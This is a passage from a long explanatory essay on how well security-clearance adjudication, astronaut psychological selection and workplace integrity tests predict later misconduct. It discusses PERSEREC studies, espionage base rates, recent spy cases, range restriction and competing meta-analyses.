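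However, Level 1 combined two very different things. A case study of a spy is about the right subject, but it is weak evidence of cause or prediction. In medicine, a report on a single patient ranks near the bottom as evidence for this reason. A guideline could therefore have plenty of Level 1 evidence that consists entirely of case studies of spies.

Most importantly, the reviewers knew of no study that had compared the results of background investigations with later security violations. Nine years earlier, in a study for PERSEREC, Carney and Marshall-Mies had examined the efficiency and effectiveness of the 1997 guidelines, but evidently that had not filled the gap.

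In the missing study, researchers would take, say, 50,000 people whom the government cleared in 1995, record what investigators had found out about each of them, and see who had committed violations by 2005. If people with debts committed violations at twice the rate of people without them, Guideline F would have real support. The government already had the files. The study couldn't show how people with the worst records would have behaved with clearances, because they never got them. But it would have been far better evidence than what the government had, which was mostly expert judgment and stories about spies.

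The review also included a table of how often investigators find each kind of issue in applicants. This is useful because, even if many spies had money problems, you can't tell whether those problems predict betrayal without knowing how many ordinary applicants have them too.

### A prediction or a verdict?

The reviewers also asked whether an adjudicator is predicting what the applicant will do or judging what the applicant has already done.

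The rules fit both readings. Maria's debts count for less because the restaurant's failure wasn't her fault, which is how a judge thinks about blame. A foreign intelligence officer looking for someone who needs money wouldn't care whose fault it was. But blame can also help predict behavior. Someone who lost $40,000 at a casino may well do it again, while Maria is unlikely to open another restaurant. So the excuse might improve the prediction, but it's unclear by how much.

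This matters because reviewers can use the file to check, on the day of the decision, whether a verdict is consistent, fair and properly explained, but they have to wait years to find out whether a prediction was right. The Defense Department has put a lot of effort into the first kind of check. PERSEREC reviewed adjudications from the 2015 and 2016 fiscal years to see whether adjudicators had documented their decisions and reasons to the required standard, which an adjudicator could meet even when approving someone who later became a spy.

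The fairness of clearance decisions is worth checking for its own sake. A PERSEREC study of 2022 data covered 437,162 people under adjudication and another 42,962 with security incidents. It found statistically significant but weak relationships between race, ethnicity and gender and outcomes such as unfavorable decisions, and it called for more research on the causes. Without data on later conduct, it's hard to tell whether such gaps come from biased adjudicators, from criteria that penalize some groups for things unrelated to risk, or from real differences in risk.

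### What caught spies can and can't teach

The Pentagon set up PERSEREC in response to the case of John Walker, a Navy communications specialist who had sold secrets to the Soviet Union for about 17 years before the FBI arrested him in 1985. According to PERSEREC's *History*, a commission formed after the case called for a research center that would give clearance policy an objective basis. The center opened in Monterey, California, in 1986 and later drafted both the 1997 guidelines and their first revision.

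It also built a database of Americans caught spying since 1947, mostly from public sources. Herbig (2008), in *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, counted 173 people up to 2007. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, counted 209. The later report compares the jobs, clearances, motives and methods of people who began spying before 1980, in the 1980s, and from 1990 on. It counts leaks, illegal exports and economic espionage along with classic spying for a foreign power.

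The files on caught spies are valuable history and can suggest which criteria to test, but they can't validate those criteria because they don't show how common the same traits are among all clearance holders. Suppose 30 percent of caught spies had serious debts (an invented figure). If 30 percent of all clearance holders also have serious debts, debt is useless as a warning sign. If only 10 percent do, spies are three times as likely to be in debt, and debt is of some use as a warning sign.

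The applicant table from the 2009 review doesn't quite supply the missing half of this comparison. After an arrest, FBI agents may spend months examining a spy's bank accounts, marriage and drinking, while an ordinary applicant gets a questionnaire, some record checks and perhaps a few interviews. Investigators will therefore find more problems in the spy even if the two people were equally troubled.

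Caught spies may also differ from those who got away. A spy who works out of conviction and lives modestly may attract less attention than one who pays off a mortgage in cash. Most spies with clearances had also passed an investigation, so the files include few people with the most glaring problems. A criterion that works very well for screening applicants could therefore look worthless in a study of people who were cleared.

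In a 2019 PERSEREC study, Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues examined 83 publicly known cases from 1985 to 2017 in which people had deliberately taken Defense Department material, classified or not, without permission. They recorded 392 variables for each case. They found no demographic profile, but did find common behavior that might have given the department a chance to step in. This finding may help a supervisor who is already worried about someone, but it doesn't show how many loyal employees behave the same way. A researcher who compared these people with loyal colleagues on all 392 variables, using the usual 5 percent threshold, would expect about 20 statistically significant differences from chance alone.

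Most of the 83 cases lasted less than two years. For a long time the government reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances about every five years, so many of these cases could have started and ended between two investigations.

### Following people forward

In 2018 PERSEREC tried a better design, event history analysis. Researchers follow a group over time and estimate how likely an event is in each period for people with different characteristics. For example, if 3 in every 1,000 divorced employees have a security incident in a given month, and 2 in every 1,000 married ones do, the monthly risk for divorced employees is one and a half times as high. Unlike the spy files, the group includes people who never do anything wrong.

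The researchers combined facts about individuals, such as marital status and education, with facts about their surroundings, such as the property crime rate in their city. They tried to predict outcomes that might come before a serious attack or leak and that happen often enough to study, rather than espionage itself. According to PERSEREC's summary, they concluded that the method was a workable way to study insider threat, which is a much weaker claim than that it can identify the right people.

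It is also unclear how an agency should use such results. If people in high-crime cities have more incidents, the agency could use that to decide where to send more security staff. But refusing someone a clearance because of the crime rate where they live would be unfair, and it would be a mistake in nearly every case.

Any study like this also needs a reliable record of who got into trouble, and a 2019 PERSEREC study suggests that the Defense Department doesn't have one. Researchers took five sets of records of events that the personnel security system ought to know about:

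- sexual assaults
- criminal investigations
- positive drug tests
- arrests, warrants and protection orders picked up by automated checks
- discharges for drugs, alcoholism or criminal misconduct

They then looked for a matching report in the security system. Depending on the source, between 65 and 99 percent of the events had none. The researchers had expected underreporting, but not this much for events so serious and so easy to define. A study that uses the security system as its criterion will count many people who had failed a drug test or been under criminal investigation as having clean records. That would make good warning signs look weaker than they are. It could also make poor warning signs look predictive, if supervisors are quicker to report the kinds of people they already distrust.

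Agencies almost never see how people they would have refused behave on the job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US nuclear power plants, came close to finding out by accident when it let some employees start work before their background investigations were complete. The GAO reported in 1988 that the commission later dismissed about 10 percent of them.

A dismissal is evidence for the criteria only if it was for something the person did at work, so the 10 percent isn't necessarily the share of bad employees that an investigation would have kept out. If an agency dismisses someone because investigators found an old conviction, the dismissal shows only that they found it. A real test of the criteria would leave such people in their jobs, under supervision, and compare them with colleagues whose files were clean, but few agencies would agree to that. Still, 10 percent is high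 enough to suggest that investigations find problems that ordinary hiring misses, whether or not those problems predict betrayal.

Abrams had wanted psychological testing for the nuclear forces. In *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues considered whether the Defense Department should test every applicant to prevent insider attacks. After reviewing the literature and interviewing experts, they concluded that personality and mental health matter to the risk, but that testing everyone would be premature. It would take a lot of money and skilled labor, and applicants who want the job have a strong reason to give false answers. The researchers recommended limiting any expansion to the highest-risk groups and including checks for deception.

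The center had already tried one way to deal with false answers. In a 2011 field test, five clinicians in a high-risk program used an assessment that relies on the clinician's judgment and doesn't take the person's answers at face value. They tried it on 26 candidates and employees over four months, and told researchers that it worked better than their existing tools for assessing personality disorders and for making recommendations that would stand up legally. It may well be better, but the test was too small and too short to show whether the assessment predicts what people do later.

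PERSEREC, which drafted the guidelines and kept the spy database, won't do the follow-up. It closed on October 1, 2024, according to OPA's *Personnel Security*, a page from its parent office in the Pentagon. Its old studies are still available, and other parts of the government can do this research, but the study that the 2009 reviewers couldn't find would take years of record-keeping.

### How rare is espionage?

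The database gives a rough estimate of the base rate. Herbig counts 209 people over the 69 years from 1947 to 2015, or about three a year. The older count of 173 people over 61 years gives almost the same rate. With about 3 million people cleared, that is roughly one in a million each year.

This estimate could be too high or too low. Some of the 209 probably had no clearance, since nobody needs one to break export laws or steal trade secrets. The number of cleared people has also changed a lot since 1947. The biggest unknown is how many spies are missing from the database because they were never caught or their cases never became public. If there are ten for every one in the database, the rate is one in 100,000 a year.

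At rates like these, even a good warning sign is of little use. In the invented figures used earlier, 30 percent of spies and 10 percent of all cleared people have serious debts. Refusing everyone with serious debts would take clearances from about 300,000 people and prevent about one known case of espionage a year. That might be worth it if the one case were another Walker, whose material let the Soviets read a great deal of secret Navy traffic. But the other 299,999 people would also be harmed, and the government would have to replace them.

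The guidelines also serve purposes other than predicting betrayal. People who drink heavily or ignore rules may lose documents, talk too much or crash cars, all of which are much more common than spying. Adjudicators have historically revoked clearances mainly over drugs, alcohol, crime and financial problems. It's quite plausible that the guidelines predict everyday unreliability fairly well and betrayal hardly at all.

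A low rate of espionage doesn't prove that the screening works, because most applicants might never have spied anyway. Measuring the guidelines' effect would require knowing how often people would spy if the government cleared them without checking, but the estimate above comes from a workforce that had mostly been through the checks.

The figures can, however, be compared with a limit such as the earlier example of one in ten thousand over a career. A risk of one in a million a year adds up to about one in 33,000 over a 30-year career, well within that limit. If ten spies escape detection for every one on record, the career risk is about one in 3,000, roughly three times the limit. The average clearance holder meets the standard only if the true number of spies is less than about 3.3 times the known number, and nobody knows whether it is. These estimates apply to the average person in an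 ordinary cleared job, who works among colleagues and whose computer use is logged.

### Two recent cases

On May 29, 2025, the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, a 28-year-old IT specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, after he left classified material at an agreed spot. He worked in the agency's insider threat division, which looks for employees who might betray it. JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty* reports that he had a Top Secret clearance with access to special programs, and that the supposed foreign official was an undercover FBI agent. ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* reports that he pleaded guilty on August 26, 2026.

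His motive seems to have been political. He had written an email attacking the Trump administration and offering secrets to a "friendly foreign government", which ClearanceJobs, citing the Washington Post, identifies as Germany. It's hard to see which guideline investigators should have used to identify him in advance. Guideline A covers disloyalty to the country, but disliking a president isn't disloyalty, and a rule that treated it that way would disqualify tens of millions of Americans after every election. He may also have become angry at the administration long after any investigator interviewed him.

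David Slater, by contrast, was a retired Army lieutenant colonel with a Top Secret clearance and a civilian job at US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. Between February and April 2022, he passed secret information about the war in Ukraine, including Russian military targets, to someone he had met on a foreign dating site. *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*, from the Air Force Office of Special Investigations, reports that he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy and was sentenced to prison.

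An adjudicator reviewing Slater's file before 2022 could have weighed decades of military service in his favor. The guidelines warn about foreign contacts and about sexual conduct that leaves someone open to pressure, so they might have applied once his online relationship began, if anyone had known about it. The FBI began investigating Laatsch in March 2025, after he sent the email, and arrested him about two months later.

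## Does astronaut selection predict how people behave?

NASA observes its applicants much more closely than a clearance investigator does. An investigator mostly reads about people and talks to those who know them, whereas NASA's examiners spend hours watching applicants work under pressure. NASA also has thousands of applicants for about ten places, so it can turn away anyone it has doubts about. If close observation by experts can predict how someone will behave years later, astronaut selection is a good place to look for the evidence.

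### What the examiners do

Beven and colleagues report that in the 2017 selection, 120 people came for a first round that included about six hours of psychological tests of personality, reasoning, and judgment in described situations. Examiners made no psychiatric diagnoses at this stage.

Fifty applicants came back for the second round, ten a week for five weeks. Each did timed individual tasks, then joined a team for tasks meant to overload its members. Psychologists watched, then discussed the exercise with each applicant. The applicants also rated one another.

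A psychologist and a psychiatrist then interviewed each finalist together for three and a half hours. One part covered the qualities NASA wanted, and another went through the diagnostic criteria for the major psychiatric disorders. Three NASA staff sat in on every interview for half an hour to keep the examiners' standards consistent. Finally, all the examiners discussed each applicant and agreed on a suitability rating and any diagnosis.

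A disqualifying diagnosis can end an application, but the selection board can choose someone with a lower suitability rating. This makes it hard to tell how much the psychologists' work changes who becomes an astronaut.

The qualities themselves have changed. In 2009 and 2013, examiners rated ten:

- coping with long separations from family
- performing under stress
- group living
- teamwork
- self-regulation
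- motivation
- judgment and decision making
- conscientiousness
- communication
- leadership

For the 2017 selection, NASA's psychologists analyzed future missions with the help of veteran space station astronauts and cut the list from ten competencies to the six given earlier. Conscientiousness, probably the closest of the ten to dependability, no longer has its own heading, though it may still be among the confidential sub-headings.

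### From test pilots to housemates

The eight-member committee that chose the first astronauts, for Project Mercury in 1959, included two psychologists and two psychiatrists. It picked seven military test pilots from 18 finalists. Mercury astronauts flew alone, for a day and a half at most, so it didn't matter much whether they could live easily with other people.

For years afterwards, examiners screened for mental illness in different ways. *Astronaut Selection and Potential Risk Management* (Kim, 2024) dates standardized screening to 1989. Long stays on the space station later made it much more important for astronauts to be pleasant company.

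By 2009 the space shuttle was about to retire, and NASA was choosing people specifically for long missions. According to *NASA Astronaut Selection 2009*, the agency received 3,535 applications, invited 123 people to the first round and 48 to the second, and chose nine. In 2017 there were 18,357 applicants, of whom NASA judged 11,886 qualified and 439 highly qualified. It cut the field to 120 before psychological testing began, so the psychologists tested less than 1 percent of applicants.

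NASA (2025) introduced its latest class in September 2025, with ten members chosen from more than 8,000 applicants. KBR, a NASA contractor, describes much the same methods in *HHPC Teams Join Forces to Execute the Selection Process* (2025), with individual exercises in a mock-up of the space station and team exercises outdoors. Trainers also pushed applicants to exhaustion in group workouts, which let astronauts on the selection board see them differently. ABC News' *NASA is looking for new astronauts to help grow its Artemis program* (2026) reports that applications for the next class closed on December 3, 2026, and that NASA expects to choose by late 2027.

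The European Space Agency's latest intake was even more selective. ESA (2022) announced that it had chosen 17 people from more than 22,500 applicants: five career astronauts, 11 reserves and one astronaut with a disability. Proespacio (2025), a Spanish space industry site, reports that just over 50 applicants remained after the medical and psychological checks, and that 25 reached a final interview with the agency's director general.

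### Does the psychiatric interview find what it looks for?

*Results of the psychiatric, select-out evaluation of US astronaut applications* (Faulk, Santy and colleagues, 1992) reports a trial of NASA's structured interview on 106 applicants who had passed the initial screening. Nine (8.5 percent) met the criteria for a diagnosis. Two of the disorders the interviewers found were disqualifying.

Applicants who want to fly have a strong reason to hide symptoms. To check for this, the researchers also counted "near" diagnoses, where an applicant met at least half of the criteria for a disorder. They took these as a sign that the interviewers had overcome the applicants' reluctance. The near diagnoses are reasonable evidence that some applicants were fairly open. But an applicant who hid every symptom would have looked the same as one who had none, so the count can't show how many applicants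 hid all their symptoms.

The study also didn't follow the applicants to see whether those with a diagnosis later did worse, and nobody could have done this for the disqualified ones, because they didn't fly. Keeping someone with a severe psychiatric disorder off a spacecraft is surely sensible, whether or not a study has measured the risk. The risk would be hard to measure from past missions because there have been so few failures. The Institute of Medicine's *Safe Passage* (2001) repeats a report that three Soviet missions ended early for partly psychological reasons. Three missions are too few to test any screening method.

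### What colleagues thought of working astronauts

The evidence on suitability is better because researchers have asked astronauts about one another. For *Validation of Astronaut Psychological "Select-In" Criteria* (1992), Rose, Helmreich and colleagues gave a personality questionnaire to 103 candidates and 66 serving shuttle astronauts. They also collected peer and supervisor ratings of all 84 astronauts then in the corps. Astronauts who combined a strong drive to achieve with good interpersonal skills were the most likely to appear in their colleagues' top five and the least likely to appear in the bottom five.

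*Psychological Predictors of Astronaut Effectiveness* (Rose et al., 1994), a later analysis of 65 astronauts, linked effectiveness to five personality scales. The more effective astronauts tended to be more agreeable, more "subordinate and gullible", and less irritable, egotistical, and open to new ideas. The relationships weren't linear, however. Only the most effective astronauts had very low levels of traits such as irritability, but high levels turned up among both the best and the worst. An agency would probably do well by favoring the calmest applicants, but it would lose some of its best people if it rejected every irritable one.

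These results are encouraging but fairly weak. With 65 people, chance alone produces a correlation of at least 0.2, positive or negative, about one time in nine, and the researchers looked at several scales. The astronauts in the 1992 study also filled in the questionnaire after they already had the job. People whose colleagues like and respect them may well describe themselves as easygoing, so the scores could partly result from success rather than predict it.

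The ratings seem sound, in that different ways of collecting them gave fairly similar results. But *Assessments of Astronaut Effectiveness* (Rose et al., 1993) found that flight assignments followed only seniority and peers' ratings of an astronaut's competence. Peers' ratings of how easy the astronaut would be to live with made no difference, and neither did supervisors' ratings. This may have been a reasonable way to choose a crew for a shuttle flight of a week or two.

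### The European data

The largest astronaut dataset comes from ESA's 2008–2009 selection. *Psychometric Personality Differences Between Candidates in Astronaut Selection* (Mittelstädt, Pecena and colleagues, 2016) uses personality questionnaires from 902 candidates. Of these, 710 failed the aptitude tests, 146 failed the second stage of exercises and interviews, and 46 were recommended. A board rated everyone who reached the second stage from 1 to 9 for overall suitability.

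Only two of the 11 scales on one questionnaire correlated significantly with the board's rating: achievement motivation (r = 0.19) and vitality, which means physical robustness and athletic ambition (r = 0.18). If the board had rated half the candidates as good, a correlation of 0.19 would mean that about 60 of every 100 high scorers got a good rating, compared with 40 of every 100 low scorers. None of the five broad traits on the other questionnaire was significantly related to the rating.

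The earlier NASA data look similar. *Personality characteristics and trait clusters in final stage astronaut selection* (Musson, Sandal and Helmreich, 2004) reports on questionnaires from 259 finalists who applied between 1989 and 1995. According to Mittelstädt and colleagues, the results showed no personality differences between the finalists NASA chose and those it turned down. This may be because NASA was then screening mostly for mental illness.

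Even a high correlation here would have been of limited use, because the criterion is a selection board's opinion, not a candidate's behavior in space. The board's rating is itself a prediction. A questionnaire could match it because both are accurate, or because both give higher scores for the same irrelevant quality, such as confidence. ESA can't easily check the rating against how astronauts behave on missions, because it has too few astronauts for reliable statistics, and publishing results on so few people could reveal who they are.

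NASA's samples are also small. It had only 32 active astronauts in November 2026, and in a group of that size a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions* covered 12 men and did not name even their space agencies.

### Range restriction

A test can be useful even if its scores correlate only weakly with performance. Suppose ten people apply to join a crew and take a teamwork test. The second row shows how well each would perform if hired. All the numbers are invented.

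| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Performance if hired | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

Across all ten, the correlation between score and performance is 0.87, so the test predicts performance very well. But the agency hires only the four people who scored 7 or more, so it sees only their performance, which is 8, 6, 9 and 7. Among those four, the correlation is exactly zero. A researcher who had only their records might conclude that the test is worthless, even though none of the six people rejected would have outperformed any of the four hired.

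Statisticians call this range restriction. When everyone hired scored high, the data can't show how low scorers would have performed. The four records don't prove that the test is good, either, because the agency would have the same records if all six rejected applicants would have performed at 8.

There is a standard correction. If r is the correlation among the people hired, and u is how many times more widely scores vary among all applicants than among those hired (the ratio of the standard deviations), then the estimated correlation for all applicants is

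r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For example, if r = 0.19 and u = 2, the corrected correlation is 0.36. The formula assumes, among other things, that the straight-line relationship among the people hired continues below the cutoff, where there are no data. That assumption is risky for astronauts, given the lopsided pattern Rose and colleagues found.

Mittelstädt and colleagues partly blame restricted range for their small effects, since people who apply to be astronauts are already unusual. This is plausible, and the questionnaire might work much better on the general public, but ESA chooses only from its applicants. Among them, the 192 candidates whom the board rated varied about as much in achievement motivation and vitality as the 710 who had already failed, so correcting for restricted range would barely change the figures.

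### Antarctica and bed rest

Researchers who want larger samples have turned to people in similar conditions on Earth. In *Predictors of Behavior and Performance in Extreme Environments*, Palinkas, Gunderson and colleagues analyzed records of 657 American men who spent a winter in Antarctica between 1963 and 1974. They tested whether the men's answers to screening questionnaires, given before they left, predicted three outcomes: evaluations by peers and supervisors, the men's choices of ideal winter companions, and their own reports of depressive symptoms.

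Background, personality, social needs and conditions at the station together explained 9 to 17 percent of the variation in these outcomes, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. Personality alone must have explained less, since the total also includes factors such as crew size and the harshness of the site.

Men did better during an Antarctic winter if they were emotionally stable and had served in the military but also, surprisingly, if they were less extraverted and less conscientious and had little desire for affection. Perhaps very orderly people suffer when there isn't much to do for months and the plans keep changing. Whatever the reason, an employer who always preferred more conscientious applicants would have chosen the wrong people.

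*Personality matters in extremely demanding environments* (Goerke, Marggraf-Micheel and colleagues, 2024) examined 68 volunteers in bed-rest experiments, in which people lie down for long periods to imitate the effects of weightlessness. Staff running the experiments rated how well each volunteer coped and cooperated. Emotional instability had the strongest correlations with the ratings. Staff also thought volunteers with low achievement motivation were more suitable, while ESA's board had preferred candidates with high achievement motivation. This may be because ambitious people get restless during bed rest, even if they would make good astronauts.

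Only emotional stability seems to help nearly everywhere. The value of most other qualities depends on the situation, so a test that predicts behavior in one place may not predict it in another. Astronauts often do a different job from the one NASA selected them for. Slack, the NASA selection psychologist, told Live Science that a new astronaut may wait up to ten years to fly, and that the job has probably changed by then.

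At best, these studies measure teamwork and emotional stability on a supervised mission. A space station crew follows a schedule from the ground, talks to mission control throughout the day, and lives a few meters from colleagues. Peers can rate only what they notice, so their ratings are weak evidence of how someone behaves in secret. Employers have tried to predict that with honesty questionnaires, which are a different kind of test. None of these researchers studied people who held great power over others, and someone who is easy to live with in orbit might handle such power well or badly.

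### The arrest of Lisa Nowak

Lisa Nowak, a Navy officer, joined NASA's astronaut corps in 1996, several years after the agency standardized its psychiatric examination. In July 2006 she flew on the space shuttle *Discovery* and helped operate its robotic arm. In February 2007 she drove about 900 miles from Houston to the Orlando airport to confront a woman who was dating a fellow astronaut Nowak had been involved with. She pepper-sprayed the woman in the parking lot. Police arrested Nowak and found a knife, a steel mallet and a BB gun among her things. In 2009 she pleaded guilty to battery and burglary of a car, and a judge sentenced her to a year's probation.

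Nobody has shown that there was anything for the examiners to find in 1996. Her arrest came eleven years later, shortly after her marriage had broken up. She was also a success by the standard NASA was selecting for, since she completed her training and did her job in orbit.

A single case also cannot establish a failure rate. If hers were the only such incident among the 359 astronaut candidates NASA had chosen by 2017, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about one in 14,000 to one in 65. Nobody knows how many of the applicants NASA rejected would have done anything similar.

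We can learn more from the case about what happened after selection. NASA asked a panel of outside medical experts, led by the Air Force physician Richard Bachmann, to review the astronauts' health care. The panel's July 2007 report didn't deal with Nowak directly. The panel found that astronauts had a thorough psychological evaluation when they joined, but no routine one in their annual medical exams afterwards. Some flight surgeons, the doctors who look after astronauts, told the panel that managers had disregarded their concerns about astronauts' fitness, and that this made them less likely to raise such concerns again. Astronauts were wary of confiding in doctors who could ground them.

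The panel also relayed anonymous accounts of astronauts drinking heavily before flights. NASA's safety chief investigated and found nothing to support them. The accounts may have been false, or people who knew about the drinking may have been unwilling to tell an official investigator.

NASA agreed to add a psychological assessment to astronauts' annual examination and to have them draw up a code of conduct. A yearly conversation with a psychologist might well help an astronaut in crisis who wants help. It is less likely to identify one who is determined to hide a problem, because an astronaut who has waited years for a flight has at least as much reason as an applicant to appear healthy.

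## How well do integrity tests predict dishonest conduct?

Integrity tests are questionnaires meant to predict theft, rule-breaking and other misconduct at work. They are easier to evaluate among shop workers than among astronauts, who are too few for good statistics and rarely have misconduct on file. Many employers of shop workers use the tests, and they catch a measurable share of those workers stealing. A grocery store has much less at stake than a missile base, but researchers there can test thousands of people, hire all of them, and count who gets caught, which nobody can do in a launch center.

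### What the tests ask

An overt test asks about dishonesty directly. These invented items are typical:

- Have you ever given a friend a discount you weren't allowed to give?
- Out of 100 cashiers, how many take money from the till at least once?
- A worker with ten years' service takes home a $5 pack of batteries. Should the company fire him?

The second and third items rest on the idea that people who steal tend to believe that everyone does it and that it isn't very serious. That's plausible, but a former store detective might also give a high number and lose points for it.

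The purpose of a personality-based integrity test is disguised. Its questions might cover whether applicants finish one job before starting the next, or whether their friends would call them a daredevil. *Integrity Testing and Counterproductive Work Behavior* (Giordano, Ones and Viswesvaran, 2020) reports that, despite this difference, scores on personality-based and overt tests are strongly related, and that both overlap heavily with a combination of conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability.

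*The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, estimated that 5,000 to 6,000 American businesses used integrity tests, mainly to fill less-skilled jobs. It linked the testing industry's growth partly to a 1988 law that stopped most private employers from using polygraphs.

The publisher or the employer adds up the points and often turns the total into a verdict such as "recommend" or "not acceptable". If the cutoff is 60 out of 100, applicants who score 59 and 12 may get the same verdict, while one who scores 61 passes. Publishers warn employers not to decide on the score alone, but the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that employers always followed this advice. A manager who reads "high risk of theft" next to an applicant's name will probably spend little time checking references.

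### The 1993 estimate

The most influential evidence for the tests comes from a study commissioned by PERSEREC, the Pentagon research office. In *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992), Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt pooled 665 validity coefficients from more than 180 studies, technical reports and private communications. They published the results in a journal as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993).

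The best-known figure for integrity tests is a validity of 0.41 for predicting supervisors' ratings of job performance. It comes from 23 coefficients covering 6,674 people who took the test as applicants and whose supervisors rated them later. This is the right design because it matches how employers use the tests.

The raw correlation in those studies was only 0.25, and two corrections raised it. The first adjusts for imprecise ratings. When two supervisors rate the same employees, their ratings correlate at only about 0.52, so even a perfect test couldn't match one supervisor's ratings perfectly. The standard correction divides the raw correlation by the square root of that figure, and 0.25/√0.52 is 0.35. The second correction is for range restriction, the problem in the earlier example of ten applicants for a crew. Scores varied about 81 percent as widely in the groups studied as among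 all applicants, and adjusting for that raises the estimate to 0.41.

The first correction is fair for estimating how well a test predicts actual performance, since it removes random disagreement between raters. It can't remove a mistake that all the raters share, so if every supervisor fails to notice the careful thieves, the corrected figure is as wrong as the raw one.

The researchers measured misconduct broadly, as counterproductive work behavior, which is deliberate conduct at work that harms the organization or its people. In their data it ranged from theft and violence to lateness. The tests' average validity for predicting it was 0.47, higher than for job performance. But results varied so much between studies that the average doesn't mean much. Sampling error and the other statistical problems the researchers corrected for explained only 9 percent of the variation.

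Ones and colleagues therefore sorted the studies by design. When job applicants took the tests and someone else recorded their later misconduct, the validity was 0.39 for overt tests and 0.29 for personality-based ones. For theft alone, the validity of overt tests was 0.13. The researchers thought this could be too low because theft records are unreliable, but even a pessimistic assumption about the records raised it only to 0.20. The tests therefore seem to measure a general tendency to be irresponsible at work, of which theft is a small and poorly predicted part.

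### The 2012 challenge

Much of this evidence came from companies that sold the tests. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, set out to see what was left if they accepted only studies that met professional standards. They kept 104. Their estimates were lower throughout:

| Corrected validity for | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
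|---|---|---|
| Job performance, all studies | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Misconduct, all measures | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Misconduct people reported themselves | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Misconduct from records or other people | 0.32 | 0.15 (records), 0.11 (other people) |

The columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the 2012 figures are corrected only for unreliable criteria, while the earlier ones are also corrected for range restriction. In the 2012 data, though, correcting for range restriction made little difference, raising the job performance figure from 0.15 to 0.18.

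The two teams do agree that the tests predict what people admit much better than what anyone else records. If two cashiers steal equally often, but one is frank and the other guarded, the frank one may give lenient answers about theft on the test and then admit to stealing, while the guarded one gets an excellent score and admits nothing. A researcher who relies on admissions will conclude that the test worked perfectly on this pair, even though it measured only their frankness.

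One extreme result in the 1992 report is a corrected correlation of 0.99 between overt test scores and self-reported misconduct, among 27,887 employees who provided both at about the same time. It is very hard to believe that any questionnaire predicts behavior that well. Some overt tests also ask about past misconduct, so part of the correlation may come from employees admitting the same acts twice.

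Records have the opposite weakness, since they miss most dishonest conduct. The true figure is higher than 0.15 if thieves get caught roughly at random, but it could be lower if the tests mostly identify thieves who are easily caught. Ones and colleagues cite research on juvenile delinquency in which admissions correlated at about 0.50 with actual behavior, so admissions have some value. The true figure is probably between those in the bottom two rows of the table, but I would put more weight on the records, because someone other than the test-taker produced them.

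### Replies and re-estimates

The sharpest disagreement is over who did the research. For job performance, Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a validity of 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by everyone else. The gap may reflect bias, but Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, replied that other explanations were possible and even likely, and that the critics should have sorted the studies by several features at once. In the 1992 data, studies that followed people over time found a validity of 0.41 for applicants and 0.26 for current employees. If publishers mostly test applicants and academics mostly test current employees, that difference could explain much of the gap.

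About 63 percent of the coefficients in the 1992 database came from unpublished material, and there was almost no difference between published and unpublished results. This is a good objection to calling the test publishers biased, but it doesn't rule out bias, because the comparison couldn't detect bad results that a publisher had withheld from both the journals and the reviewers.

Ones and colleagues also argued that the 2012 review used only part of the data, included scales that weren't integrity tests, and handled range restriction badly. In *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (2012), Harris, Jones and colleagues complained that the review left out several kinds of study, including comparisons between contrasted groups (such as prisoners and job applicants) and before-and-after studies of company losses.

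That complaint is weak. The 1992 report had itself conceded that such studies aren't convincing on their own. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a company whose losses fell most in the first two months after it switched from polygraphs to an integrity test. Nearly all of its staff must have been there before the switch, so better hiring can't have been the main cause. The publishers made a stronger point when they noted that employers combine integrity tests with other checks. An employer therefore needs to know how much the test adds to those checks.

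Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, re-examined the job performance figures. They argued that researchers had overcorrected for range restriction for decades, and they lowered the estimates for many hiring methods. Integrity tests were a partial exception. Using the studies that followed applicants, they revised the older estimate to 0.44, slightly above the original, and the newer one to 0.18.

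The corrections can't explain this gap, because the raw correlations were already 0.25 and 0.11. Each figure came from about two dozen studies with roughly 7,000 people. In 2012, Sackett and a colleague tried to find out why the two reviews disagreed, but failed. The 1993 article didn't list its studies with their results, and outsiders can't get the unpublished data.

Sackett and colleagues used a weighted average of the two reviews, 0.31. This would put integrity tests level with tests of cognitive ability, below structured interviews (0.42) and above ordinary conscientiousness questionnaires (0.19). The average is reasonable to use for an employer who has to choose a method now, but if one of the reviews is badly wrong, the average is too. It also covers only job performance.

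More recent work examines the personality traits behind misconduct. In *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, Roth and Klehe (2025) pooled research on psychopathy at work covering 49,350 people. Hedrih (2026) describes a meta-analysis of the same subject in a news report, *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*. According to the report, people with stronger psychopathic traits tended to commit more misconduct. *Clusters of general counterproductive behavior and associated personality profiles* (2026) brings together earlier meta-analyses to look for a common basis for theft, aggression and dishonesty inside and outside work.

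None of this settles how well integrity tests work in hiring, since people may describe themselves very differently when a job depends on it. Some researchers also still have a commercial interest in the tests they study. Boudreaux, Muller and colleagues (2026) studied two Hogan personality questionnaires in *Normal and Derailing Personality Predictors of Counterproductive Work Behaviors*, and three of the four researchers work for Hogan.

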